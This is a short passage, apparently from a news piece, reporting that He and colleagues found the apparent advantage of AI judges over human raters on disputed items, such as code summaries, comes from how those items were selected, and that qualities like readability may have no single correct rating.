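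Selecting items because raters disagreed on them automatically made those raters look worse than the judge. The AI judges seemed to do better than people on some of the most disputed items, but when He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person appeared to have the same advantage. They also argue that subjective qualities such as readability may have no single correct rating.
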